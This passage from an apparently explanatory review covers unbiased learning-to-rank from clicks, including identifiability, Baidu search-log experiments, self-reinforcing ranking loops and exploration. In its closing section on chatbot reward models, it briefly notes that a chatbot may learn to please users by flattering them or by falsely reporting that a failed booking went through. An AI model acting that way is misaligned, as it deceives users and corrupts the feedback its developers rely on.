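| No correction | 0.521 | 0.665 | – | – |
| Expectation-maximisation | 0.580 | 0.752 | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| DLA, which also learns examination and relevance together | 0.707 | 0.789 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Two-tower model | 0.830 | 0.857 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Even without the swap, all three corrections predicted the click probabilities almost perfectly, with a squared error below one in a hundred million, but they produced different explanations of the same clicks. Testing on fresh clicks would therefore not have exposed the problem. Showing one item from one group of ranks at a rank in the other group, and collecting clicks on it there, was enough to bring their results close to each other and to the truth.

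### Choosing a swap, or doing without one

If the ranks form K separate groups, K − 1 swaps are enough to connect them. This is far fewer than in the usual experiments, which swap results at random across all queries. Any connecting swap would do with unlimited data, but some need many more showings than others. Chen and colleagues derived a formula for this. The number of showings needed for a given precision is proportional to

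1/(r × o₁) + 1/(r × o₂) − 2

where r is the item's relevance and o₁ and o₂ are the examination probabilities of the two ranks. For an item of relevance 0.8 at ranks that users examine 90% and 50% of the time, this is about 1.9. For an item of relevance 0.2 at ranks that they examine 50% and 10% of the time, it is 58, so the second swap needs about 30 times as many showings. The operator doesn't know these values exactly but can use rough estimates to choose.

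The alternative is to assume that users examine two ranks from different groups equally often. This needs no new data, but the accuracy of the result depends on the assumption. In the four-item example, assuming that users examine ranks 2 and 3 with the same probability of 0.8 gives G a relevance of 0.5. If users actually examine rank 3 half the time, G's true relevance is 0.8. Chen and colleagues showed that the possible error grows with the difference between the two examination probabilities, so neighbouring ranks are the best candidates. In the two-group simulation, this assumption gave perfect rankings and a correlation of 0.975.

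The condition is easy to meet when examination depends only on rank. Two standard datasets from Yahoo and Istella, with the top ten documents displayed, met it. But researchers often model examination as also depending on other factors, such as query type or a result's appearance. Each combination is then a separate point in the graph. When Chen and colleagues assigned contexts at random, 20 context types were enough to disconnect the graph on the Istella data, and 200 on the Yahoo data. On TianGong-ST, a large dataset from real searches, they counted 20,704 combinations of rank and result type, which fell into 2,900 separate groups.

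A more realistic description of user behaviour can make relevance impossible to recover. In the extreme case, the context is unique each time an item is shown. A model could then predict the clicks perfectly by giving every item a relevance of 1 and attributing all differences in clicks to context. Because the relevance scores would all be equal, they could not be used to rank the items.

Connecting the groups by assumption had only a small effect in the larger simulations. With 5,000 context types on the Yahoo data, DLA scored 0.741 on test queries, the same as with no correction, and 0.745 after Chen and colleagues treated similar contexts as equal. When a detailed click model can't be estimated from the log, an operator may do better with a simpler one that can.

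### Similar items in place of swaps

The graph condition treats every item as separate, so clicks on one reveal nothing about another. Most real systems predict relevance from features such as how many query words appear in a document's title, and then similar items can do some of the work of swaps. Hager and colleagues analysed this for two-tower models, which compute the click probability as

P(click) = σ(θₖ + r(x))

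Here θₖ is a score for rank k, r(x) is a score for an item with features x, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number z into a probability. The system uses both scores in training but ranks items by r(x) alone.

These models have the same ambiguity as before, with addition instead of multiplication. If some items appear only at rank 3, raising θ₃ by 1 and lowering those items' relevance scores by 1 leaves every click probability unchanged. A smooth function r(x) rules this out when similar items appear at other ranks, because it cannot give very different scores to items with nearly the same features.

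Suppose two documents have almost identical features. One always appears first and gets clicks half the time, so its total score is 0. The other always appears second and gets clicks 27% of the time, so its total score is about −1. If the relevance function is smooth enough that the documents' relevance scores can differ by at most 0.1, then the effect of the second rank minus that of the first must be between −1.1 and −0.9. This range narrows as the documents' features become more similar.

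Hager and colleagues proved that this works for all ranks if the features of items at different ranks overlap enough to connect the graph. The relevance scores are then approximately identifiable up to a common constant, which does not affect the order. In their simulations, models that used features recovered the correct position effects even when the engine never changed its rankings, while a model with a separate parameter for each item needed some items to swap ranks.

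The result depends on how smooth the relevance function is. If a small difference in features can cause a large difference in relevance, the range for the position effect becomes too wide to be useful. A good production ranker also tends to put documents with strong features at the top and those with weak features at the bottom, so fewer similar documents appear at ranks far apart. For these reasons, the researchers still recommend collecting some randomised data where possible.

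### When the logging policy distorts the estimates

Earlier studies had reported that two-tower models got worse as the production ranker got better. One explanation was that a good ranker places relevant items at the top, so the model cannot separate relevance from position. Hager and colleagues found this explanation unsatisfactory because the model already takes both into account. They showed that once the parameters are identifiable, the production ranker distorts only misspecified models.

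To see why, consider what training does with unlimited data. It adjusts each item's relevance score until

Σₖ π(d, k) × [true click probability of d at k − predicted click probability] = 0

where π(d, k) is how often the policy displays item d at rank k. A similar equation holds for each rank. A correctly specified model can make every bracket zero, so the equations hold whatever the values of π.

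A misspecified model cannot eliminate the error at every rank, so positive errors at some ranks must balance negative errors at others, with each error weighted by π. The naive learner is an extreme case because it has no score for position, so its estimate for item B depended on how often the engine showed B first.

Hager and colleagues reproduced the reported decline by simulating engines that sorted documents by expert judgments, with varying amounts of noise. The two-tower model ranked worse as the order became less random. They argue that the simulation partly caused this decline, because the experts' judgments contained information that was missing from the documents' features. This led to the same kind of error as withholding features did in their experiment on the Bing data. Business rules that the new model does not receive could cause the same kind of error on a real engine. Fitting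 a linear model to more complicated behaviour also caused errors that grew as the rankings became less random.

They advise operators to check whether a model's errors in predicting clicks are related to where the logging policy placed the items. This check can detect misspecification but not a lack of identifiability, since a model can assign G any relevance from 0.4 to 1 and still predict clicks without error.

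### Reporting a range instead of a single value

An operator would at least like to know which estimates the data cannot settle. The 2026 click model by Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis is designed to show this through the width of its distributions for relevance and examination. These are beta distributions, which cover the range from 0 to 1. For each item, a neural network predicts the distribution's centre and a confidence value, and higher confidence makes the distribution narrower.

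The researchers trained the model on 100,000 simulated searches from each of two datasets, Microsoft's and Istella's, and repeated the experiment 15 times. The simulated users examined rank k with probability 1/k. The model's distributions for these probabilities were centred around the true values, while a conventional model that gave single values consistently underestimated them at the first three ranks. The new model also predicted new clicks better. The researchers tentatively attribute this to its ability to start with almost no assumptions about the probabilities, whereas a conventional model has to start with specific values.

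They caution that the distributions can shrink to single points even when other values remain possible. This follows from the training objective, which rewards distributions that give the observed clicks a high average likelihood. That average cannot exceed the likelihood at the single best set of values, so a model that puts all its probability on that set gets the highest possible score.

For the item shown only at rank 3, examination and relevance could be 0.5 and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, or any other pair whose product is 0.2. But the model treats the two quantities as independent. If it gave equal weight to 0.4 and 0.5 for each, it would also give weight to the pairs 0.4 and 0.4, with a product of 0.16, and 0.5 and 0.5, with a product of 0.25. After 1,000 showings with 200 clicks, each of these is more than 200 times less likely than the pairs that fit. The model would then score only about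 half as well as one that committed to a single pair that fits, so training discourages it from representing this uncertainty.

To counteract this, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis can add a reward for wider distributions and stop training early. A small reward lowered the model's confidence in its relevance estimates with little loss of accuracy in predicting clicks, but a large one made the distributions too wide to be informative. There is no objective test for the right width, so they judged the distributions for the examination probabilities by eye. Most of the model's distributions for how many clicks other rankers would receive covered the true number, but a few clearly missed it. The simulated engine also varied its rankings at random, which would have placed the same documents at several ranks. The experiment therefore does not show whether the distributions would widen when the ranks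 are not connected, which is when an operator would most need the warning.

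## Measuring the error on real search logs

Operators usually test a ranker on clicks held out from training. These clicks come from the same results pages as the training clicks, so they carry the same presentation bias. A naive learner can therefore get better at predicting them while the quality of its rankings stays the same or gets worse.

In the two-item example, A (relevance 0.4) always appears above B (relevance 0.6), and their click probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30. If an item's click probability is p and its click-through rate comes from n showings, the expected squared error of that rate on a fresh click is

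p(1 − p) + p(1 − p)/n

The first term is the randomness of the click, and the second is the variance of the estimate. The table gives this error averaged over the two items.

| Showings of each item | Squared error on fresh clicks | Chance of wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.236 | 75% |
| 100 | 0.227 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 0.225 | nearly 100% |

An operator who watched only the middle column would conclude that more clicks were helping.

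Correcting clicks for presentation bias can still leave some error, because the correction may use the wrong propensities. This error is "generally not observable from clicks alone", according to *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*. Researchers therefore need a separate source of data to measure it, usually expert ratings, but few public datasets contain both ratings and real clicks from the same search engine.

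### Baidu's search logs

The largest such dataset comes from the Chinese search engine Baidu and contains more than 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022. Experts rated 397,572 query-document pairs for relevance on a scale from 0 to 4. When Baidu's researchers released the dataset, they reported that four standard corrections did not perform significantly better overall than training on raw clicks.

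In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) repeated and extended those experiments because they had doubts about the original set-up. A random ordering of the rated documents scored higher than every ranker in the original comparison. The weights for position bias came from a software library instead of Baidu's own data. More than 20% of the documents were placeholders, such as a box showing what other people had searched for.

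After removing the placeholders, the team trained on about 1.8 million sessions containing 11.7 million different query-document pairs, and used another 590,000 sessions for validation and testing. Users clicked nothing in more than half the sessions. The team estimated position bias in four ways, three of which compared clicks on the same document at different ranks. All four showed that users examined lower results much less often, so the clicks had a substantial bias to correct.

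The researchers compared three naive learners with six corrected ones: inverse propensity weighting (in two versions), the two-tower model, expectation-maximisation, DLA and pairwise debiasing. Pairwise debiasing is the method behind Unbiased LambdaMART, whose stated assumptions leave no position bias to correct.

The learners also differed in their loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. A pointwise loss scores the prediction for each document separately, while a listwise loss compares all the documents on a page. LambdaRank compares pairs of documents and gives more weight to pairs whose order affects the ranking score more.

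Every learner was a small neural network. The team tried three sets of input features: the output of a language model that Baidu released, that of a language model they trained themselves, and traditional word-matching scores. They tuned the learners' settings and ran each learner five times.

### Better click predictions without better rankings

The ranking score in the table adds up gains for the first ten documents, based on the experts' ratings and the logarithmic rank weights introduced earlier. Higher is better. The click error is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the learner assigned to what the user did, so lower is better. Only the pointwise learners predict click probabilities.

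| Loss | Correction | Click error, own language model | Ranking score, own language model | Ranking score, word matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | None | 0.221 | 7.55 | 6.76 |
| Pointwise | Two-tower | 0.213 | 7.64 | 6.70 |
| Pointwise | Expectation-maximisation | 0.215 | 7.66 | 6.73 |
| Pointwise | Weighting | 0.214 | 7.44 | 6.72 |
| Listwise | None | – | 7.84 | 7.44 |
| Listwise | Weighting | – | 7.89 | 7.52 |
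| Listwise | DLA | – | 7.89 | 7.51 |
| LambdaRank | None | – | 8.23 | 7.81 |
| LambdaRank | Pairwise debiasing | – | 8.22 | 7.76 |

All three pointwise corrections improved click prediction with every set of features. But they hardly changed the ranking score, and sometimes lowered it. The largest gain from a correction in the table is 0.11. With the team's own language model, switching from the pointwise loss to LambdaRank without any correction raised the score by 0.69. Features mattered even more. The naive pointwise learner scored 6.11 with Baidu's language model and 7.55 with the team's own. A random order scored 6.69, higher than every learner that used Baidu's language model.

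BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores documents by how well their words match the query, reached 9.54 without any training, and no click-trained ranker came close. The word-matching features included the BM25 score, so a network could have done as well by ranking documents by that score alone. Training on clicks instead produced a ranking that was worse by the experts' standard.

Hager and colleagues also trained six language models from scratch to see whether corrections work better during that training. Each model processed 512 million documents. The best one used a listwise loss without correction and scored 8.48. Weighting lowered that score to 7.45, and DLA lowered it to 7.80. With a pointwise loss, the two-tower correction raised the score from 7.25 to 7.46, but weighting lowered it to 6.30. The team trained only one model of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to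 chance.

None of these experiments varied the number of clicks. They show how far click-trained rankers fall short of the experts' standard at one quantity of data, but not whether more clicks would have narrowed that gap.

### Later work on the Baidu data

In *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models*, de Haan and Hager (2024) used the same features to train a ranker on expert ratings and tested it on ratings it had not seen. It scored 10.95, compared with 7.46 for a naive ranker and 7.62 for a two-tower model, both trained on clicks with roughly ten times as many query-document pairs. The features therefore contained enough information for a much better ranking by the experts' standard.

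The expert-trained ranker used decision trees and the other two used neural networks, so the type of model could explain part of the gap. This is unlikely, because de Haan and Hager also trained decision trees to reproduce Baidu's ordering, and these scored only 7.33. A more serious problem is that the expert-trained ranker learned from the same kind of documents that appeared in the test.

Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) tried to describe Baidu's users more accurately in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*. They found that about two-thirds of sessions with any clicks had only one, and nearly all the rest had two. Most of the displayed results were relevant, but users left many of them unclicked because they had already found what they needed. Their method, DualIPW, also accounts for the probability that users click anything in a given list.

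Scores are fractions of the best possible score for each query. Weighting by position alone scored 0.493, slightly below the naive ranker's 0.495, while DualIPW scored 0.502. DualIPW's improvement over the naive ranker is statistically significant but only about 1.5%. BM25 scored 0.477, below the naive ranker, whereas it had beaten every click-trained ranker in the 2024 study. One likely reason is that the rankers' features now included a relevance score from a stronger language model.

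The same paper gives a small example of more informative clicks making up for having fewer of them. The researchers trained separate rankers on sessions in which users clicked only the first result, only the second, and so on. The ranker trained on fourth-place clicks outperformed those trained on second- and third-place clicks, despite having much less data. On a phone, the first three results usually fill the screen, so someone who clicks the fourth has probably scrolled past the others and rejected them.

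Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) made it practical to fit detailed click models to the whole dataset with CLAX, software that processes more than a billion sessions in about two hours on a single graphics processor. They report that neural versions of these models can rank better than two-tower models.

Ma (2026), in *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User*, replaced clicks with how far down the page users looked. In his model, users keep reading until the best result they have found stands out enough from what they expect of the page. A ranker trained on this signal agreed with Baidu's experts more closely than click-trained rankers did. Both kinds of ranker used the same features and sessions, so the improvement must come from how he interpreted the behaviour. Other researchers have yet to confirm this result, which comes from a single preprint.

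### Failed corrections or the wrong yardstick

The disagreement between click prediction and expert ratings may mean that the corrections failed to recover what users want, or that they succeeded but the experts were rating something else.

The improvements from DualIPW and Ma's model support the view that the corrections failed. If describing users differently moves rankings closer to the experts' ratings, at least part of the gap comes from the earlier descriptions. Hager and colleagues are not convinced that complicated user behaviour is the whole explanation, because simple corrections still helped in simulations with complicated users. They also think a lack of identifiability is unlikely, since their four estimates of position bias agreed. However, they suspect that Baidu moved documents between ranks for reasons related to the search, not at random, in which case all four estimates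 could share the same error.

The experts' ratings may also be wrong, because the experts have to guess what users want. A ranking that serves users better could therefore score worse on those ratings. Hager and colleagues raise this possibility but had no data to test it.

*Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) compares rankers trained on clicks with rankers trained on relevance labels from a large language model, scoring both against expert ratings on a private dataset from Baidu.

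| Frequency of the query | Trained on clicks | Trained on language-model labels |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.627 | 0.620 |
| Middle | 0.638 | 0.654 |
| Low | 0.571 | 0.621 |

The researchers suggest that clicks reflect a page's authority and quality, which matter most when many pages match the query equally well. Clicks do worst on rare queries, where there are few of them to learn from. If the only problem were that users and experts have different standards, clicks should do badly on frequent queries too, so part of the gap seems to come from the click data itself.

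A difference between the training and test documents may explain much of BM25's success. The clicks cover only the top ten results, while the experts also rated documents from the top 1,000. Nearly every result on the first page matches the words of the query, so word matching barely helps predict which one users will click. In the larger set, word matching separates plausible documents from clearly irrelevant ones. In another experiment, on data from the Chinese search engine Sogou, Yu and colleagues found that click-trained rankers improved when the training data also included clearly irrelevant documents. They had manually checked only ten such documents, so this evidence is preliminary. But collecting more clicks on the top ten results would not correct this selection bias.

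To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need clicks on the same queries and documents that the experts rated, preferably from pages that showed the results in random order. They could then check which ranker better predicts what users choose. If the expert-trained ranker predicts better, the corrections have failed. If a corrected ranker predicts better but still scores worse on the experts' ratings, the ratings are a poor measure of what users want.

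Even when results are shown in random order, it remains somewhat uncertain whether users were satisfied with what they clicked. Data on purchases or completed bookings would help. Ma describes a similar uncertainty about reading depth. Someone may stop reading because they found a good result or because they gave up, and more records of where people stopped cannot distinguish between the two.

### Finding the cause of a flat learning curve

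A ranker may have stopped improving because its feedback is biased, but there are other common causes. The model may be too weak to represent what users want. The remaining error may be noise that no model can predict. Or the score may be so close to its maximum that it can hardly rise.

The most direct test is to train the same model on a small unbiased sample, such as clicks from randomly ordered results. If it ranks better than before, the original clicks were limiting its performance. If it doesn't, the result is less clear, because the sample may have been too small. Training a larger model on the original clicks then helps to show whether the first model was too weak.

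A small random sample can be enough to show that B is better, even when a million ordinary searches favor A. If the engine shows A and B in random order, users examine each 75% of the time, so A gets clicks in 0.4 × 0.75 = 30% of showings and B in 45%. After 100 such searches, the chance that A still leads is about 1%, using the same approximation as before. This also works under trust bias, because random order splits the extra clicks at the top equally between A and B.

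Noise limits how accurate a ranking can be when people type the same query but want different things. If 60% of those who search for "michael jordan" want the basketball player and 40% want the statistician, any single ranking puts the wrong man first for at least 40% of them. More data won't change this unless the engine knows more about who is searching. To check for this limit, an operator can divide the randomised traffic in half and rank the items by their click rates in one half. If that ranking does no better on the other half than the model does, the model has probably learned most of what there is to learn.

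A metric near its maximum can hide differences between rankers. Yu and colleagues tested six click-trained rankers on frequent queries from Sogou, and all six scored between 0.942 and 0.947 out of 1. On rare queries, with only the first result judged, the same rankers scored 0.63 to 0.64. To look for hidden differences, an operator can switch to harder queries or a stricter metric, or compare two rankers on live users, for example by interleaving their results.

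| Cause | Same model, small unbiased sample | Larger model, same clicks | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased feedback | Ranks better | Predicts clicks at least as well but may not rank better | Live users prefer the ranker trained on unbiased data |
| Model too weak | Ranks no better | Ranks better | A larger model also does better on the unbiased sample |
| Irreducible noise | Ranks no better | Ranks no better | One half of the randomised traffic predicts the other no better than the model does |
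| Metric near its maximum | Score barely changes | Score barely changes | Harder queries or live users reveal a difference |

Several causes can be present at once, so the results may not fit the table neatly. On Baidu's data, the expert-trained ranker comes closest to the first test, but its training data differed from the click data in which documents were judged and who judged them, as well as in position bias. The public logs also contain no randomised traffic, which could help separate these causes.

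### What companies have published

Companies have reported some gains from corrections, such as the improvement of about 2% on email search described earlier, though the same correction made little difference on file search. In their 2025 analysis of two-tower models, Hager and colleagues cite papers describing their use at Airbnb, Yandex and YouTube. This use shows that large operators consider the approach worthwhile, but it doesn't show how much of any improvement comes from correcting position bias. A company that introduces a two-tower model may change its features and loss at the same time, and on Baidu's data both mattered far more than the correction.

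Companies also have more reason to publish a successful system than a correction that made no difference, so published results probably overstate how often corrections help. Baidu is an exception, because its researchers reported disappointing results and released the data, which let outsiders find the placeholder documents and the borrowed position weights. Outsiders cannot check the comparison between clicks and language-model labels in the same way, because it used a private Baidu dataset.

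## Retraining on clicks that the ranking itself produced

A live search engine that repeatedly retrains on new clicks and displays the new ranking may still not correct its mistakes. More records under one logging policy make the click-through rates more precise but leave the error floor unchanged. Records collected after retraining come from a new logging policy, and if the order of the results has changed, the floor can change too. But a naive learner picks the next order using clicks that the last order influenced, and this feedback loop may lead it to pick the same order again.

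### Orders that sustain themselves

Items A and B again have relevances of 0.4 and 0.6, and users examine the first position always and the second half the time.

| Displayed order | A's click-through rate | B's click-through rate | Order after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.40 | 0.30 | A, B |
| B, A | 0.20 | 0.60 | B, A |

Either order produces clicks that reinforce it, so the order that lasts depends on the first ranker. If that ranker happened to put A on top, A will stay there even if the engine retrains every night for years.

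Retraining does fix large errors. If B's relevance were 0.9, it would move up at the first retraining and stay up. In longer lists, an item can also climb in stages. Suppose users examine rank k with probability 1/k, nine items have a relevance of 0.4, and a tenth with a relevance of 0.52 starts at the bottom. Its click rate of 0.052 is higher than those of the items at ranks 8 and 9, so it moves to rank 8. Four more retrainings take it to rank 4, where its click rate is 0.130. The item at rank 3 has a click rate of 0.133, so the best item on the page stays at rank 4 no matter how many more times the system is retrained.

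Chance can also break the loop, but less often when each retraining uses more clicks. Suppose the engine shows A first and retrains only on its latest clicks. With 20 showings of each item, B comes out ahead by luck about 25% of the time. Once B is on top, it loses its place in only about 0.2% of retrainings, so the engine soon finds the right order and mostly keeps it. With 1,000 showings, the chance that B gets ahead falls to roughly one in a million per retraining, so the wrong order lasts much longer.

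Morik, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank*, simulated an engine that ranked 30 real news articles and updated the ranking after every reader. The simulated readers examined the article at rank k with probability 1/log₂(k + 1). The naive version of the engine sorted the articles by their total clicks. Its average error in estimating relevance stopped falling at around 0.25, even though every click came from the newest ranking. When the first readers were all right-leaning and the next group all left-leaning, then even after 3,000 readers the early clicks still affected how the naive version treated the two sides.

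This affects new items most. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* describes how search engines that rank pages by popularity shut out good new pages, which cannot become popular until people see them. It cites a simulation by Cho and Roy in which a good page took more than 60 times as long to become widely known when people relied heavily on such an engine as when they found pages only by browsing.

### Weighting inside the loop

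Inverse propensity weighting can break the loop without deliberate variation. Even with A on top, B's weighted estimate is 0.6, so B moves up at the next retraining. Morik and colleagues proved that the weighted estimate stays unbiased no matter how the rankings depend on earlier clicks. Once the engine has produced a ranking, the chance that the next user will examine each item is known, so the earlier proof applies to each user in turn. In their simulation, the weighted estimate converged to the true relevances regardless of which readers came first.

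The simulated readers made this fairly easy, because they examined even the thirtieth article 20% of the time. On a real platform with millions of items, most never appear on the page, and weighting cannot help them unless the engine sometimes shows them. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) argues that a recommender avoids the loop if it estimates how its recommendations affect ratings.

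### How much variation is enough

As calculated earlier, a naive learner that pools each item's clicks from both positions still ranks A above B if the engine swaps the two items on 10% of pages. It gets the order right only if the engine swaps them on more than 20%. The closer the two items are in relevance, the more swaps are needed. If B's relevance were 0.5, the engine would have to swap them on more than a third of pages.

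The engine can use the same swaps much more efficiently by comparing items at the same rank. In first place, B gets clicks 60% of the time and A 40%. In second place, B gets clicks 30% of the time and A 20%. B's rate is higher in both positions at any swap rate. The last column of the table shows approximately how many pages the engine must display before the first-place comparison has a 95% chance of being right.

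| Pages swapped | A's pooled rate | B's pooled rate | Naive order | Pages needed for first-place comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.398 | 0.303 | Wrong | 1,640 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.33 | Wrong | 180 |
| 30% | 0.34 | 0.39 | Right | 77 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.45 | Right | 65 |

If 10% of pages show the results in swapped order, a method that compares clicks on results in the same position can learn the correct order from 180 pages, while a naive learner would still get it wrong after a billion.

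Radlinski and Joachims, in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, turned this comparison into a method called FairPairs. For each search, the engine divides the results into neighbouring pairs, starting at random from either the first or the second result, and swaps the two results in each pair with probability one half, so no result moves more than one place. A click on the lower item of a pair counts as a vote for it over the item above. In the example, B is clicked on 30% of the pages where it is the lower item, and A on 20%, so the votes favour B. Users' trust in high ranks doesn't distort the vote, because each item in a pair is equally likely to be the lower one.

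The proof needs two assumptions. Clicks must depend on how relevant the results are and not on which documents they are, so users must not skip a relevant page because they already know it. A result's own relevance must also affect its clicks more than the relevance of the result above it does. Under these conditions, a learner with enough votes on every pair will find a perfect ranking if it can represent one.

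Radlinski and Joachims tested the assumptions on live users of arXiv's search engine over about three months, with 44,399 queries and 48,976 clicks. They had no expert ratings, so they inserted the fiftieth result among the top eight and assumed that it was usually less relevant. When it was the lower item of a pair, it got significantly fewer clicks than the top five results did in the same position. The test supports the method's votes, but the researchers didn't retrain the engine on them, so it doesn't show that retraining on them would break the feedback loop in a live system.

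### Learning while varying the ranking

An online learning-to-rank algorithm varies the ranking for each user and updates itself after each response. The oldest method, dueling bandit gradient descent, interleaves the current ranker's results with those of a slightly altered copy. If users click more on the copy's results, the algorithm moves the ranker a little toward the copy.

*To Model or to Intervene* (Jagerman, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2019) describes a newer method, pairwise differentiable gradient descent (PDGD). It draws each displayed list at random, giving items with higher scores a better chance of a high place. When a user clicks one item and passes over another, the algorithm records a preference for the clicked item. It weights that preference by the probability of the same list with the two items swapped, divided by the combined probability of the swapped list and the displayed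 one.

Suppose the algorithm currently puts A first 90% of the time. If clicks on the two items are independent, the probability of each preference is as follows.

| Displayed order | How often | User prefers B | User prefers A | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 90% | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| B, A | 10% | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.9 |

Without the weights, A would lead B by 0.26 to 0.21, and the loop would continue. With them, each order counts equally, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9, and B leads by 0.059 to 0.032. B's score therefore rises, and the algorithm shows it first more often. The algorithm doesn't require an estimate of how often users examine each rank. It relies on the weaker assumption that, when two items swap places, users will favour the more relevant one overall.

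### What the variation costs

Each varied page may be worse than the best ranking the engine already has. In the example, a page with A first scores about 0.07 lower than a page with B first. Once the engine has found the right order, swapping A and B on 10% of pages lowers the average score by less than 0.01, while keeping the wrong order lowers every page's score by about 0.07. Swaps at the top of the list lower the score most, as in the email and file searches described earlier.

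An operator can limit the harm from random exchanges by stopping them once the better order is clear. BubbleRank, described in *Optimizing Ranking Systems Online as Bandits* (2021), starts from an existing list and randomly exchanges neighbouring items only until there is enough click evidence to tell which is better. It then fixes their order permanently.

Jagerman and colleagues tested PDGD and the weighted learners with simulated clicks on the Yahoo data, starting both from a production ranker trained on 1% of the judgments. The rankings PDGD displayed were substantially worse than the production ranker's at first, then became better after a period that depended on the simulated users.

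| Simulated users | Searches before PDGD's pages were considerably better |
|---|---|
| Never click irrelevant results, and examine everything | 1,000 |
| Click 10% of the irrelevant results they examine | 2,000 |
| Click almost at random | 21,000 |

A large search engine would pass even the last figure quickly, but a small company's internal search might not.

The researchers also retrained and redeployed the weighted learners every 200,000 searches, which is close to what the objection describes. This helped a lot when each page showed only ten results, because new rankings brought new documents into view. When users clicked almost at random, redeployment made the rankings worse, even though the learners had the correct propensities. The weighted estimates varied so much that the engine deployed bad rankers and then collected its next clicks on their results. When clicks had little noise,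 redeployment gave users better pages than PDGD did, because it didn't show them random variations as PDGD does.

So neither approach is always better, and varying the rankings did not reduce the number of clicks needed. Oosterhuis and de Rijke later combined the two approaches in an estimator that accounts for changes to the logging policy during data collection. In their partly simulated tests, it benefited greatly from such changes, unlike earlier weighted methods.

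### Simulated loops in recommender systems

Recommender systems have the same loop, but each user sees different items. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed preferences, who were more likely to choose items near the top of their list. The recommender either trained once, halfway through 100 rounds, or retrained in each of the last 90 rounds. The researchers repeated each simulation with ten random seeds.

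The study measured how much similar users' choices overlapped, relative to users who received ideal recommendations. When the recommenders were trained only once, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, it rose above that level for every recommender except the random one, without a corresponding benefit to users. Users whose choices became most alike tended to lose the most. In a preliminary test, weighting increased the benefit to users and reduced the overlap.

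The finding about overlap depends on how overlap is measured. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) notes that Chaney and colleagues matched users by the recommender's estimate of their tastes, which changes at every retraining. Matching users by their true tastes gave very different results in a largely unchanged simulation. The loss of benefit to users is more relevant here than the overlap, since people with similar tastes should make similar choices.

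Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied a loop in which the users themselves change. In their simulation, a recommender showed one user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. The user's interest in a displayed item moved slightly in one direction after a click and in the other if there was none. On average over 30 runs, interests became extreme under all five recommenders. This happened fastest with a recommender given information about which items would change the user most, second fastest with one given the user's exact current interests, and slowest with random recommendations. The second recommender's estimates had no error, so correcting for presentation bias would not have helped. In these simulations, the best remedies were to keep exploring at random and to keep adding new items.

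More recent studies retrain on a realistic schedule. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) models an online shop and finds that the loop broadens what each customer buys while concentrating total sales on fewer items. It also describes the existing evidence as sparse and often contradictory. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) starts from six months of real interactions, then simulates two more years while varying how often users follow the recommendations. User behaviour inside the loop is therefore still modelled.

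### Live experiments

On a live platform, an ordinary A/B test can miss the benefit of exploration. Users in the test group see less certain recommendations and may be less satisfied at first, while the models for both groups train on the same pool of data, so both can benefit from the feedback that exploration collects. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem in experiments on a Google short-video platform that serves billions of people.

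In one experiment, the team divided both the videos and the users into test and control groups. In the test group, the system reserved some slots for new and rarely watched videos. To avoid crediting a video for this extra exposure, the team counted only the positive responses it received after it was no longer eligible for those slots. Over three months, the number of videos with more than 10,000 such responses was 48% higher than in the control group, and the number with more than 10 million was 54% higher. Many videos that viewers would have liked had evidently been in the same position as item B.

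In a four-week live test on Facebook Watch, reported in *PIE* (2023), exploration increased the platform's measure of strong connections between viewers and video creators by 3.5%. This figure combines the effect of showing people unfamiliar videos with the effect of training on their responses.

Su and colleagues measured the training effect separately. They kept two logs, one from the usual ranking and one from a ranking that added random variation to each video's score, with more variation where the model was less certain. They trained a model on each log and then ran both in the same system without exploration. The model trained on the varied log produced higher user satisfaction, and its advantage kept growing for three months. The control model, trained on the usual log, was retrained on fresh clicks throughout, so fresh clicks alone did not make up for the lack of variation. But they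 reported only the difference between the two models, so the control model may also have been improving, though more slowly.

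## Language models trained on user reactions

A chatbot usually shows one answer at a time, so it has no ranks and no position bias. Its users still provide the kind of evidence that a search engine collects when they copy an answer, press a thumbs-up button, rephrase the question, or leave. Developers often train on this evidence in two stages. They first train a reward model, which predicts how much users will like a given answer. They then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often.

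User reactions can mislead this training in three ways. Feedback may be systematically missing, for example because people copy code but rarely copy even good advice. Users may reward the wrong answer, as when they approve of one because it flatters them. Or the chatbot may learn to get a good reaction without giving a good answer, for example by telling a user that a failed booking went through. Nearly all studies of these problems used a single quantity of data, so they can show that a bias exists but not whether improvement levels off as data increases.

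### Satisfied users who leave no record

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, address missing feedback with a method called ImplicitRM, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They use copying as their example. In their model, the log records a copy only if the user is satisfied with the answer and also inclined to act:

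copy = satisfied × inclined to act

Each quantity is 1 or 0. This is the position-based model with the user's inclination to act replacing examination. A missing copy is as ambiguous as a missing click, because a satisfied user who only reads the answer leaves the same record as a dissatisfied one.

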